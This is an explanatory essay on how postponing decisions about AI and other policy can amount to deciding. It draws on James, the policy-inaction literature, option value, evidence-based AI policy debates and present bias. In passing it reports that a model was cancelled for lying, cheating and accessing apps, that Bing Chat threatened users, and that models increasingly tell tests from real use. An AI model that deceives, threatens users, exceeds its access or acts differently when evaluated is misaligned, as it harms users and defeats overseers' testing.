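# When Postponing a Decision Amounts to Making It: Deferral in AI Oversight and Institutional Review

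## What makes a postponement a decision?

Companies, regulators and legislatures often put off decisions about artificial intelligence, and the effect of a delay depends on what continues in the meantime. A company that postpones the release of a new model keeps it off the market, but if the company postpones a safeguard for a model already on sale, people go on using that model without the safeguard.

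Recent events at OpenAI come close to both halves of the contrast. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a new model called Astra because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, as TechSpot reported. The wait ended in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But ChatGPT had already been on the market for years when OpenAI began to roll out additional protections for teenagers in August 2026, while facing lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI may simply have needed the time to build those protections, in which case it postponed nothing. But a company that did put off such a safeguard would also leave its users without it in the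 meantime.

A *deferral* postpones a decision that someone has the power to make now. The *default* is what stays in force, or what happens, while nobody decides. A *de facto decision* is a situation that has the same effect as a decision, though nobody formally made one.

A de facto decision lacks the open announcement and stated reason of a formal refusal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not quite meet its bar for safety. If the company had instead moved the launch to November, then to January, then to the spring, customers would still have had no access to the model, but critics would have had no formal decision to dispute.

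Defaults often come from the law, and the deferring body may have had no part in setting them. In a hypothetical country, hospitals may not buy an AI tool that reads X-rays until a regulator approves it, but anyone may sell an AI hiring tool until a regulator bans it. If both regulators put off their decisions for a year, hospitals go without the X-ray tool during that year, while the hiring tool stays in use.

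Postponing also differs from handing a question to someone else, although English uses the verb "defer" for both. A manager who defers a decision puts it off, while one who defers *to* the safety team lets the team decide, and the team may answer the same afternoon. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019), following the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, lists "buck passing" and procrastination as separate ways policymakers cope with pressure. The two can occur together. An AI agent that asks a person for permission has passed the question on, and if the person doesn't reply, the person is the one postponing the decision.

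### James's forced option

William James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* contains a well-known philosophical statement of the idea that leaving a question open can amount to answering it. James was defending the right to hold religious beliefs on less than conclusive evidence, and he needed to show that a cautious person who waits for more evidence also takes a risk. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an "option". An option is avoidable if one can decline both sides, as one can avoid choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one by staying at home. It is forced if the two sides exhaust the possibilities. The choice between accepting a certain truth and going without it is forced, because anyone who postpones it goes without that truth in the meantime.

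James describes a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not perfectly sure she will prove an angel once they are married. He never rejects her, but he loses the chance of that marriage as surely as if he had married someone else. James concludes that leaving such a question open is itself a decision, "just like deciding yes or no", with the same risk of losing the truth. He also remarks, almost in passing, that people waiting for proof act "more or less as if religion were not true". This remark matters most for institutions, because people who wait must do something in the meantime, and what they do usually fits one answer better than the other.

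James's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to institutions. In his examples, waiting always amounts to a "no" because going without is the default. More generally, waiting reliably favours whatever the default is. While a regulator is undecided about withdrawing a chatbot, the chatbot stays on sale, and while it is undecided about admitting one, the chatbot stays off the market. In both cases the regulator has in effect answered "no", but the public can buy the chatbot only in the first.

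The effect of a postponement also depends on how long it lasts. The suitor loses everything because he hesitates *indefinitely*; a week's hesitation would have lost him only a week. Leaving a question unanswered can therefore have the effect of a refusal from the first day, but only for as long as the delay lasts. It amounts to a final refusal once the opportunity is gone, for instance when the woman marries somebody else. James calls an option "momentous" when the opportunity is unique and the stake large, and "trivial" when the stake is small or the decision can be reversed later. A forced option may be trivial, and then postponing it does little harm.

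Institutions often have a middle course that James's suitor lacks. A regulator can postpone the main question and change the default in the meantime, for example by restricting a chatbot to adults while it studies the effects on children. The regulator has then made a real decision about the interim, and the option was less forced than it looked. This seems to be the most serious limit on applying James's argument to public bodies, because the argument holds in full only when the body leaves the default alone.

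James thought that for most scientific questions it does not matter when the answer comes, so it is sensible to keep weighing reasons until the evidence arrives. Judges, however, have to rule on the best evidence they can get at the time. His warning about waiting applied only to forced options, where we wait "at our peril as much as if we believed".

### Five reasons for doing nothing

The closest subject in political science is policy inaction, which McConnell and 't Hart define as an instance or pattern of non-intervention by policymakers, public organisations, governments or policy networks. The issue must fall, at least potentially, within their jurisdiction, and other plausible interventions must have been open to them. The plausibility requirement keeps the definition from covering everything a government does not do. Letting inflation erode a welfare benefit counts as inaction, because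 the government could plausibly have raised the benefit with prices. Not abolishing all social services overnight does not count, because nobody seriously contemplated it.

McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five types of inaction by what drives them. For example, an imaginary labour authority is responsible for making employers test their AI hiring tools for bias but has so far required nothing. The reason would differ with each type.

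| Type | What drives it | What becomes of the alternatives | The labour authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | A conscious choice not to act, or not to act now | Policymakers keep them off the agenda | It wants a year of complaints before it writes a rule |
| Ideological | Conviction | They are out of bounds | Its leaders think the market should discipline employers |
| Imposed | Acceptance that powerful actors or institutions will not give their support | They would not win approval | It has a draft, but a ministry that must co-sign refuses |
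| Reluctant | Acceptance that the tools or resources are missing | They would not work in practice | It has no staff able to test the tools |
| Inadvertent | Limited attention and institutional blind spots | Nobody has them in view | Complaints land in a unit for wage disputes and go no further |

A job applicant faces an untested tool in every row. The typology sorts reasons, and the reasons make no difference to the effect on the applicant, at least for now. They do make a difference to whether the authority is deferring anything. The calculating authority plainly is. The ideological one has already answered the question, even if it prefers to describe its answer as a postponement. Where a ministry withholds its signature, the ministry is the better candidate for the charge of deferral. The authority without testers is a borderline case, since it may or may not have been able to hire some.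 As for the misdirected complaints, nobody has put off a question that nobody has noticed, though that changes on the day an official reads one and lays it aside. (Someone may also have made sure that no complaint would ever arrive, which political scientists call a nondecision.)

Calculated inaction is not always discreditable. McConnell and 't Hart see no reason to prefer action to inaction in advance, and they cite the advice to let an intractable conflict "ripen" before trying to settle it. They also warn that the motives for inaction are disputable. When a powerful lobby blocks a reform, the government's inaction looks reluctant, but it is also intentional, because giving way was the easiest option.

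Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026) argue in *Overlooking the obvious* that these types are hard to tell apart in practice, because officials who ignore an issue on purpose often rely on information that their organisation has already filtered. One of their two cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Lower-level officials at the tax authority had long noticed that its fraud detection practices were going wrong, but top-level decision makers did not act, and the authority went on unjustly reclaiming thousands of euros from financially vulnerable families. Van der Heijden and Kuipers trace this inaction mainly to goals, roles and reporting lines that kept the warnings from influencing decisions. The case is about fraud detection in general, but the same could happen to warnings about an AI system if they had to pass through the same kind of hierarchy.

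### Does a decision need intent?

An obvious objection to treating a postponement as a decision is that deciding means settling on something, and a committee that runs out of time has settled on nothing. None of its members formed an intention. And if effects alone made something a decision, every public body would be making countless decisions at every moment, most of them about matters it has never heard of.

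The objection seems right about the word "decision", which is why the qualifier "de facto" is needed. Calling a postponement a de facto decision means claiming that it leaves things as they would be if the body had decided. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on what anyone intended, and one can check it by looking at who is allowed to sell, use or do what. The worry about countless decisions is weaker, because a deferral requires that somebody has actually put off a question the body has the power to answer.

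A reader may still suspect that the phrase assumes blame without arguing for it. *Take a Leap of Faith*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, retells an older example from William Clifford, the philosopher James was answering. A shipowner wonders whether his ship is still seaworthy. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself into believing that the ship is sound and sends it out. It sinks with everyone aboard. The owner meant no harm and sincerely believed in his ship, but Clifford still holds him responsible for the deaths, and most people would agree.

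The owner doubted the ship but put his doubts aside because acting on them would be expensive. An owner with no reason to doubt the ship would be in a different position, so the case shows that someone can be responsible without bad intent, but not without warning. The Dutch tax authority was also warned. Van der Heijden and Kuipers accept that searching for culprits may be politically justified, and several ministers resigned over the two scandals they study, but they think the search can hide how an organisation produces such a pattern without anyone planning it. An institution can therefore be responsible for a postponement that none of its members intended as a refusal. Courts have also sometimes treated an agency's silence as a refusal.

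Intent still affects how much blame an individual deserves and which remedy is likely to work. A deadline may get a stalling body to act, but it will do little if the body's officials never see the complaints.

Clifford and James disagreed about the ethics of belief, but their examples differ partly because of their defaults, meaning what happens if the person waits. If Clifford's shipowner waits for better evidence, the ship stays in port and the passengers live, whereas James's suitor ends up alone if he does the same. These outcomes make caution look wise in Clifford's example and foolish in James's, even before any argument about evidence.

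### Four working tests

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask of any particular case, though they don't provide a formula for when a postponement becomes a decision. The questions are this report's own; neither James nor the writers on inaction propose them.

1. *Does the default favour one side?* A quick way to find out is to ask who would be content if the question never came up again. For an unbuilt safeguard, that may well be the seller who would have to pay for it. Some defaults favour nobody: if two firms await a ruling on which of two data formats to adopt, and neither can start without it, the delay costs both and decides nothing between them. This test gives the direction of a postponement. It does not show that the waiting is wrong.

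2. *Could the body decide now?* An agency that still needs a statute before it can act is not deferring. A divided legislature is, because it has the power and lacks only the agreement. Shortage of staff or expertise calls for a further look at how the shortage arose, since a body that declined to hire testers last year has helped to bring about its own incapacity this year.

3. *Has anything been learned since the last postponement?* The thing to compare is the reason the body gave each time. If it waited for a study, received the study and now waits for another on the same point, the wait has stopped serving its stated purpose. The comparison is easier when the body has named what it is waiting for. OpenAI at one stage had its largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold and had not said when it would resume, according to eWeek's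 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A missing date does not make a pause permanent, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

4. *Is it getting harder to choose otherwise?* While the labour authority waits, employers may build their recruitment around the hiring tools and let go the people who used to read applications. A rule that would have been cheap in the first year may be very expensive by the fourth. The postponed release of Astra went differently: after the wait OpenAI could still launch the model, and did.

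The answers are matters of degree, and they can conflict. If the default favours one side and the body is free to decide, postponing the decision amounts to choosing that side for as long as the postponement lasts. It starts to become a lasting choice when the body has nothing more to learn by waiting, or when the alternatives are becoming unavailable. The hardest cases are those in which the body is still learning something useful while it loses alternatives, because waiting improves the decision but leaves fewer options to choose from.

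## When is it right to wait?

Economists have studied the trade-off between learning more and losing alternatives since the 1970s, first for decisions about land and pollution and later for company investments. *Option value* is their term for what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could either develop or preserve. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but once it builds, it cannot bring the valley back if people later turn out to value it highly. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who compares the two uses on today's best estimates, as if nobody would learn anything more, undervalues preservation. Economists call the missing amount "quasi-option value". Fisher and Hanemann explain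 in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986) that even a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average result should place extra value on the freedom to use later information.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up that option (*Metis AI*, 2026, summarizing the book). The company should therefore build only if it expects the factory to earn enough to cover the value of the lost option as well as the cost of construction.

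Many delays have no option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that an option holder needs three things: a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A committee that keeps a question open but does not intend to return to it fails the last condition. Option value also differs from present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate burdens, because even a body without that habit would have this reason to wait.

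### When both the rule and the harm are hard to undo

In the example of the valley, waiting keeps every alternative open, but this is rarely true for regulators. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a rule against pollution may force power companies to install expensive equipment, and they can't recover that money if the rule is later repealed. This is a reason to wait, but pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out both effects, so it can err in either direction.

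Fisher and Hanemann studied a case in which acting preserves flexibility because doing nothing is the irreversible step. Sewage feeds the algae in a lake, and the trout decline. If the authority stops the sewage too late, another species may have taken the trout's place, and the trout may never return even once the water is clean. If the authority stops the sewage early and then learns that the trout were in no danger, it can let the discharges resume.

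Small changes in assumptions can reverse whether it is better to wait. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) compares adopting a pollution policy now with deciding in ten years, when the government will know whether each ton of the pollutant costs society $10 or $30 a year. The policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. On today's average estimate of $20, its benefits exceed its costs by $0.5 billion, which would ordinarily justify adopting it now. But waiting is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will find it does not need the policy. This result assumes that 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.

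New technologies raise the same problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma* after the British scholar David Collingridge. Liu explains in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and harder to control once they are visible, because people and businesses then depend on it. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people still pick and pack them. Employment statistics show that the workers still have jobs, but generally don't show that the jobs have changed. A government that waits for the statistics to change may find that companies have already rebuilt their warehouses around the robots.

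The dilemma alone does not favour early rules, since a government that knows little about a technology can easily shape it badly. Whether to wait depends largely on how fast the government learns compared with how fast it loses alternatives. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that, in climate policy, waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

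### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would cost $40 million. There is a 50% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, it will cause $100 million in damage without the rule and none with it. Never adopting the rule therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, so adopting it now is better than never adopting it.

The regulator can also wait one round, say a year, for a study that will show whether the danger is real. If it is, the year without a rule does harm worth 10. There is also a probability *q* that the rule becomes impossible to adopt during that year, perhaps because too many businesses have come to depend on the product.

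If the danger is not real, the regulator drops the rule and loses nothing. If it is real, the regulator loses 10 from the year's harm and then either 40 from the rule, with probability 1 − q, or 100 from the danger, with probability q. The expected loss in that case is 10 + 40(1 − q) + 100q, or 50 + 60q. Since the danger is real half the time, waiting has an expected loss of 25 + 30q, which is below 40 only if q is below 0.5.

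If the study reveals nothing, however, waiting is worse than acting now at any value of q. The expected harm during the year is 5. The regulator then adopts the rule if it still can, paying 40 with probability 1 − q, or faces an expected loss of 50 with probability q. The total is 45 + 10q.

| Chance of losing the rule (q) | Act now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait, learn nothing, then act if possible |
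|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 31 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 49 | 53 |

Repeated waiting makes the regulator much more likely to lose the chance to adopt the rule. If the risk of losing it in each round is q = 0.2, the chance that the regulator can still adopt the rule is 80% after one round, but only 0.8^5, or about 33%, after five. A regulator that renews its postponement every year may notice only the 20% risk each time.

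Real studies often fall between revealing everything and revealing nothing. If q is 0.2 and the regulator acts after any round that reveals nothing, waiting is better than acting now only if the round has more than about a 44% chance of revealing the truth.

A rule is easier to justify early if it is easier to undo. Suppose the truth about the danger would come out with or without the rule, and the regulator could repeal the rule after a year and recover half its cost if the danger turned out not to be real. Acting now would then cost 30 on average, slightly less than the 31 that waiting costs when q = 0.2.

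If the regulator can always adopt the rule next year, a bigger danger is a reason to hurry only if it also does more harm during the year, because the rule will still prevent the later harm. But if the regulator might lose the chance to adopt the rule, a bigger danger is a reason to act sooner. If the harm would be 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is better only if q is below about 3%. Two people can therefore accept this reasoning and still disagree about whether to wait, because one of them fears a much larger disaster or thinks the chance to prevent it will soon be gone.

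### Should AI rules wait for evidence?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. In his veto message, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and criticises the position behind them.

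Some of the statements come close to the theory of option value. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before pursuing "highly committal" policy. This leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a regulator in the worked example cannot know whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.005, and at 0.005 a rule costing 40 would be a waste. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

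Early rules can also go out of date. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But developers now also improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this may make such thresholds less effective. A legislature that had waited might have chosen a better measure.

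The report by Bengio and colleagues, to which more than 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy. It describes an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years, even if nobody later postpones its start date.

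Some details in the same report suggest that waiting can do harm. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it. A rule about who may have such a model is of little use once the model has been released. Regulators may also learn less than they hope from another year of testing. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

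Casper and colleagues go further and doubt that enough evidence will arrive by itself. Fisher and Hanemann's model assumes that the authority learns the same amount whatever it decides, either through the passage of time or from separate research. That is doubtful for AI, because companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report on the incident. Companies also have a legal reason to keep warnings out of writing, since an opposing lawyer may later show them to a jury. A record without accidents may also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986.

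Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. For AI, process rules could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess risks and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

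The worked example supports them, provided the process rule costs little and produces evidence. With q = 0.2, suppose a year of waiting without a reporting duty has a 30% chance of revealing the truth. Waiting then costs 42.2, so the regulator does better to adopt the main rule at once for 40. If a reporting duty that costs 2 raises the chance to 80%, waiting with that duty in force costs 36.2 in total, less than either of the other options.

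Critics can dispute both conditions. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, and complying with all of them would take a company considerable work. They reply that major developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. This seems a fair reply for the largest companies, but less so for newcomers. Another objection is that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

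"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" also argues that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It prints three statements side by side with their subjects blacked out: a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the Lofgren letter about SB 1047. It is hard to tell which is which. The resemblance shows how easily an industry can abuse the argument. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI, because honest people with little evidence would write much the same thing. A more revealing test is whether those who call for more evidence also support measures that would produce it.

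Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested in the same month as the veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues favour public disclosure by AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also count well-founded predictions as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm.

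Bommasani and colleagues warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and their main example is the internet. Its early designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, although researchers were writing about computer crime in the 1970s. In 1988 a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers did not address the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to remove as the internet grew into a commercial network.

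The internet shows that people can notice a problem early and still fail to fix it in time. It is a less convincing argument for early rules in general, because Bommasani and colleagues credit the same early design with enormous benefits, and nobody knows how much of those benefits a stricter design would have prevented. Bommasani and colleagues are also unsure whether those who warn of the most extreme risks from AI are right. If those people are right, they write, the harm from inaction now is extremely high. In the worked example, people who give such warnings are like the regulator who faces a danger of 1,000 and can accept only a 3% chance of losing the rule.

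### Waiting until the race is won

Another argument for postponing AI rules is about competition with China more than evidence. Its proponents say that the United States is racing China to build the most capable AI and that rules would slow American companies down, so the country should not adopt them until it has won. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the measure did not become law.

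Option value can make it look reasonable for a country to put off regulating AI until it has won the race. If a country that falls behind can never catch up, a rule that makes it lose the lead does permanent damage, whereas a country that wins first can still regulate afterwards.

Abiri accepts national security as the aim and asks whether giving up regulation would serve it. For it to do so, a lead in AI would have to last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Regulation would also have to slow innovation substantially. Abiri cites research finding that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technologies. Finally, the extra speed would have to make the country safer on balance. Abiri expects the reverse, because a lack of safeguards would help hostile states spread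 disinformation and small groups develop biological weapons, and might later lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The shrinking gap is strong evidence against a lasting lead, but supporters of the race argument can also cite it, because a country only a few months ahead could lose its lead by delaying a few months. The research on environmental rules may also not apply to AI companies, whose products change much faster than cars or power stations.

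Still, if neither country can build a lasting lead, a government that promises to regulate after winning the race may never have to keep its promise. New evidence about the risks would not end the wait either, because the promise depends only on winning. Supporters could answer this objection by defining what counts as winning or by setting a date. The proposed moratorium did have an end date, but it was ten years away, and the chance to adopt a rule could be lost before then. If the risk of losing it were 20% a year, as in the worked example, there would be only about an 11% chance that the rule could still be adopted after ten years.

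## Why do people keep postponing what they mean to decide?

Option value can make waiting sensible, but people also put off decisions they intend to make when they have nothing to learn by waiting. Economists attribute part of this to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate drawbacks and benefits. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) presents a model in which even a slight present bias can lead someone to put off a worthwhile task forever.

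### Always next week

Suppose the manager of a small clinic means to write a rule on how staff should check the summaries that an AI tool makes of patients' records. Writing it is an unpleasant job, which she would pay $100 to avoid. Once it exists, the rule saves her trouble worth $5 in every later week. In the model, she values any plan by adding up its costs and benefits like this:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

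Here *u*₀ is what the plan brings this week, *u*₁ what it brings next week, and so on. δ (delta) stands for ordinary impatience. If δ is 0.999, each week counts 0.1% less than the week before, which comes to about 5% over a year. β (beta) stands for present bias. If β is 0.9, everything after this week counts a further 10% less, whether it is one week away or fifty.

This extra 10% makes people change their minds. Today the manager hardly cares whether she does the job in week 10 or week 11. But when week 10 arrives, doing the job means taking on its full burden immediately, and waiting another week makes that burden seem about 10% smaller.

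With δ alone, the rule's benefits total 4,995, and β reduces them to 4,495.5. After subtracting the cost of 100, writing the rule today is worth 4,395.5. If she plans to write it later, the cost is in the future too, so discounting reduces it as well.

| When she would write the rule | Value of the plan to her today |
|---|---|
| Today | 4,395.5 |
| In one week | 4,401.1 |
| In two weeks | 4,396.7 |
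| In three weeks | 4,392.3 |

Next week looks best, so she waits. More generally, take any task with a one-off cost *c* and a benefit *v* in every later week. Doing it next week looks better than doing it now if

*c*(1 − βδ) > βδ*v*.

The left side is what the manager saves, as she sees it today, by moving the cost to next week, about 10.1 in the example. The right side is the one week of benefits she gives up, about 4.5. She gets the benefits of all the other weeks either way, so they drop out of the comparison. That is why she can put off a rule worth thousands of dollars in total to save a few dollars. She would write the rule at once only if it saved her more than about $11.22 a week.

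What she does next depends on how she expects to behave later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people *naive* if they do not foresee that they will be just as biased in the future. A naive manager believes that she will write the rule next week. When next week comes, she faces the same numbers and makes the same plan, so she never writes the rule. After a year she has given up benefits of about $260 to avoid a job that would have cost her $100.

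A *sophisticated* manager has the same bias but knows that she will still have it next week. She would accept a delay of one or two weeks but would rather write the rule today than in three weeks, so she writes it now if she expects that skipping today would lead to a three-week delay. In the model, she finishes it in the first, second or third week. Rabin and O'Donoghue likewise conclude in *Doing It Now or Later* that when a task has an immediate cost, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people.

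Most people are probably somewhere in between, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any degree of naivety, however slight, is enough to produce endless delay on some task. Suppose the manager's β is 0.9 but she believes it will be 0.92 from next week on. She then expects that her future self would tolerate a delay of one week but not of two. She therefore believes that skipping today will delay the task by two weeks at most, which she finds acceptable, so she skips every time.

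They do not think people wait forever. Deadlines intervene, and someone who has broken the same promise to herself many times may stop believing it. But they suspect that people learn slowly from these broken promises and seldom apply the lesson to the next task.

### When a better option prevents a good one

The manager could also write a much simpler rule telling staff to read each summary before filing it. It would cost her $10 and save her $3 a week. If this were the only rule she had in mind, she would write it today, because a week's delay would save her about $1.00 and cost her about $2.70.

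But the detailed rule is worth more to her (4,395.5 against 2,687.3 for the simple one), so if she has thought of both, she plans to write the detailed one. She then puts it off every week, and the clinic has neither rule. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that she chooses *which* task to do by its long-run value, but *when* to do it by comparing the effort with one week's benefits. An ambitious plan can easily have the highest long-run value and still take more effort than one week's benefits seem to justify. Sophisticated people would carry out the better plan within a few weeks.

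A legislature could be in a similar position if it could pass a short law this month imposing a reporting duty on AI companies, but prefers to wait for a comprehensive law in the next session. Waiting is reasonable if the comprehensive law passes, but if the legislature postpones it every session, it will have neither law.

The same mechanism can make people procrastinate more when more is at stake, though high enough stakes can also stop them from procrastinating. In a numerical example by O'Donoghue and Rabin, with β at 0.6 and δ at 0.8, a person can do a task that takes no effort and brings a benefit of 11 in every later period, or one that takes 40 units of effort and brings 20. She does the effortless task at once. If both benefits double, she plans to do the harder task but keeps postponing it, and does neither. If they double again, she would lose so much by waiting even one period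 that she does the harder task immediately.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that people are less likely to do nothing when a quick fix is available, but that the fix makes them slower to finish the job. Half an hour with a tarpaulin stops a roof from leaking, and then there is less reason to repair it this week. In the clinic, the manager may not write even the simple rule as a stopgap. If she is naive, she expects to write the detailed rule next week, so she thinks the simple one would be useful for only a week. That week is worth about $2.70 to her, and the simple rule costs $10.

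### Staying with what already exists

Present bias does not fully explain how people respond to defaults. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of an American company's retirement savings plan. Only 37% of employees joined when they had to sign up, but 86% took part once the company enrolled them unless they objected. Procrastination could explain that difference. It is harder to use procrastination to explain why employees who did change the company's standard settings tended to choose something close to them, because they had already made the effort to decide.

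In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named this tendency *status quo bias*, which means choosing the existing state more often than its merits explain. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them first-year business students. Some students read a neutral version of a problem, in which all options were new, while others read a version in which one of the same options was already in place.

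In one problem, students chose how a national safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. When all four options were new, 18% chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to highways. When the commission already divided its budget that way, 52% chose this option, compared with 16% when a different division was in place. In another problem, the students played a water commissioner during a drought. The average amount they gave the town rose from 153,000 to 200,000 acre-feet as the amount the previous commissioner had given it rose from 100,000 to 300,000.

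Across all the problems of the first kind, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option chosen by half the students in a neutral version would be chosen by about 59% when it was the status quo. Unpopular options gained the most in proportion. But only 31 of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level, and in one version of a problem about leasing aircraft the results went slightly the other way.

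They also looked at real decisions, such as Harvard University employees' choice of health insurance plans. In 1986, among employees aged 42 to 51, about 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 23% of recent arrivals. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some may have had a good reason to stay, because the old plan let patients choose their own doctors. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield offered a cheaper plan that also let patients choose, 466 employees switched to it within a year.

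Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original problems with American adults recruited online, in two rounds of 311 and 316 participants. They published their plans in advance. They judged that the original experiments had often used too few people to measure the effect precisely. The bias appeared again in three of the four problems, most strongly in the one about the safety budget. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

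Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because changing its colour costs nothing and carries no risk. In the other problems, participants may have imagined drawbacks to changing that the text did not mention, such as having to move house for a new job. If so, part of the apparent bias is ordinary caution. The safety budget is still evidence that an arrangement can gain support merely by being in place, but an official who keeps an old rule because change is expensive need not be biased.

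### Do difficult choices make people wait?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students could keep the existing arrangement but could not postpone the choice. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) let people defer, and argued that people are more likely to do so when choosing one option means giving up an advantage of the other.

UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) describes one of the experiments. When people could buy a popular Sony CD player at a good price, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When the shop also had a more expensive and more sophisticated Aiwa player, 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa and 46% chose to wait. If people simply picked whatever they valued most, adding the Aiwa might lead some Sony buyers to switch, but it should not lead more people to wait.

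Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir found something similar among professionals in 1995. When doctors had one medicine to consider, 72% prescribed it, but only 53% prescribed one when they had two to choose from. Legislators deciding about hospital closures also leaned towards the status quo when they had too many choices, according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

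Later work makes these findings look much less secure. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Some replications repeated the old experiments directly, and others tested the same idea with new material. The researchers tested whether people defer more when two options conflict than when there is only one option or one of the two is clearly better, and whether harder trade-offs lead to more deferral than easier ones. The results cast doubt on all these effects, and the researchers conclude that a robust link between conflict and deferral has yet to be shown.

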